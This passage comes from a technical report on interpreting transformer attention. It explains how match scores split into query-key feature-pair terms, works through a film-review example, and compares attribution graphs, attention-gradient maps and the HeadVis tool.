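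Like the methods in this report, these graphs are made by keeping the attention weights fixed and calculating how a change would pass through them. As with Ali and colleagues' constant attention, this makes the links simple to calculate but doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. Each model also needs its own trained substitute, which may not reproduce the original exactly, whereas an attention-gradient map needs no extra training.

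Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part in July 2025. The query and the key behind a match score are each a linear function of an internal vector. If the vector behind the query is a sum of features f_m, and the vector behind the key is a sum of features g_n, the score splits into one term for each pair (leaving out constant terms):

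e = Σ_m Σ_n (W_Q f_m)·(W_K g_n) / √d

In the film review, "great" has a match score of ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Suppose that one pair of features, "looking for praise" in the query and "praise" in the key, contributes +1.1 and all the other pairs together contribute −0.18. Without the praise pair, attention to "great" would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and the class score would drop from +0.12 to −0.82, reversing the verdict. The attention-gradient product starts from the weight of 0.5, so it can't show which feature pairs produced that weight.

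*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) also splits match scores into interpretable parts, but does so by looking for small groups of directions in which queries and keys align. The researchers developed the method in a simplified setting where they could check it analytically.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool of the same name that helps researchers find out what an attention head generally does. A user picks a head and sees the texts in which it is most active, its attention patterns, and measures such as how often it attends to the previous token. According to the page for Anthropic's *headvis* code, the tool can also split a single attention link into the pairs of features behind it. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, June 2026) announced a public version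 that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

A head's behavior over many texts doesn't show whether it helped or hurt a particular answer, so the two approaches could complement each other. An attention-gradient product could pick out the few heads and links that seem to matter for one word, and HeadVis could then show what those heads usually do. But a head may not be the right unit. *Progress on Attention*, preliminary work by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, studies attention superposition, in which heads don't correspond neatly to separate functions. If one function is spread over two heads whose products have opposite signs, GAE's clipping overstates the support.

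None of these tools gives a complete account of a model's reasoning. Researchers could still compare how well attribution graphs and attention-gradient maps show whether each input word supports or opposes the answer. They would add up all the paths in the graph from each word to the answer to get a signed value per word, then remove the words one at a time to see which method's signs were right more often.
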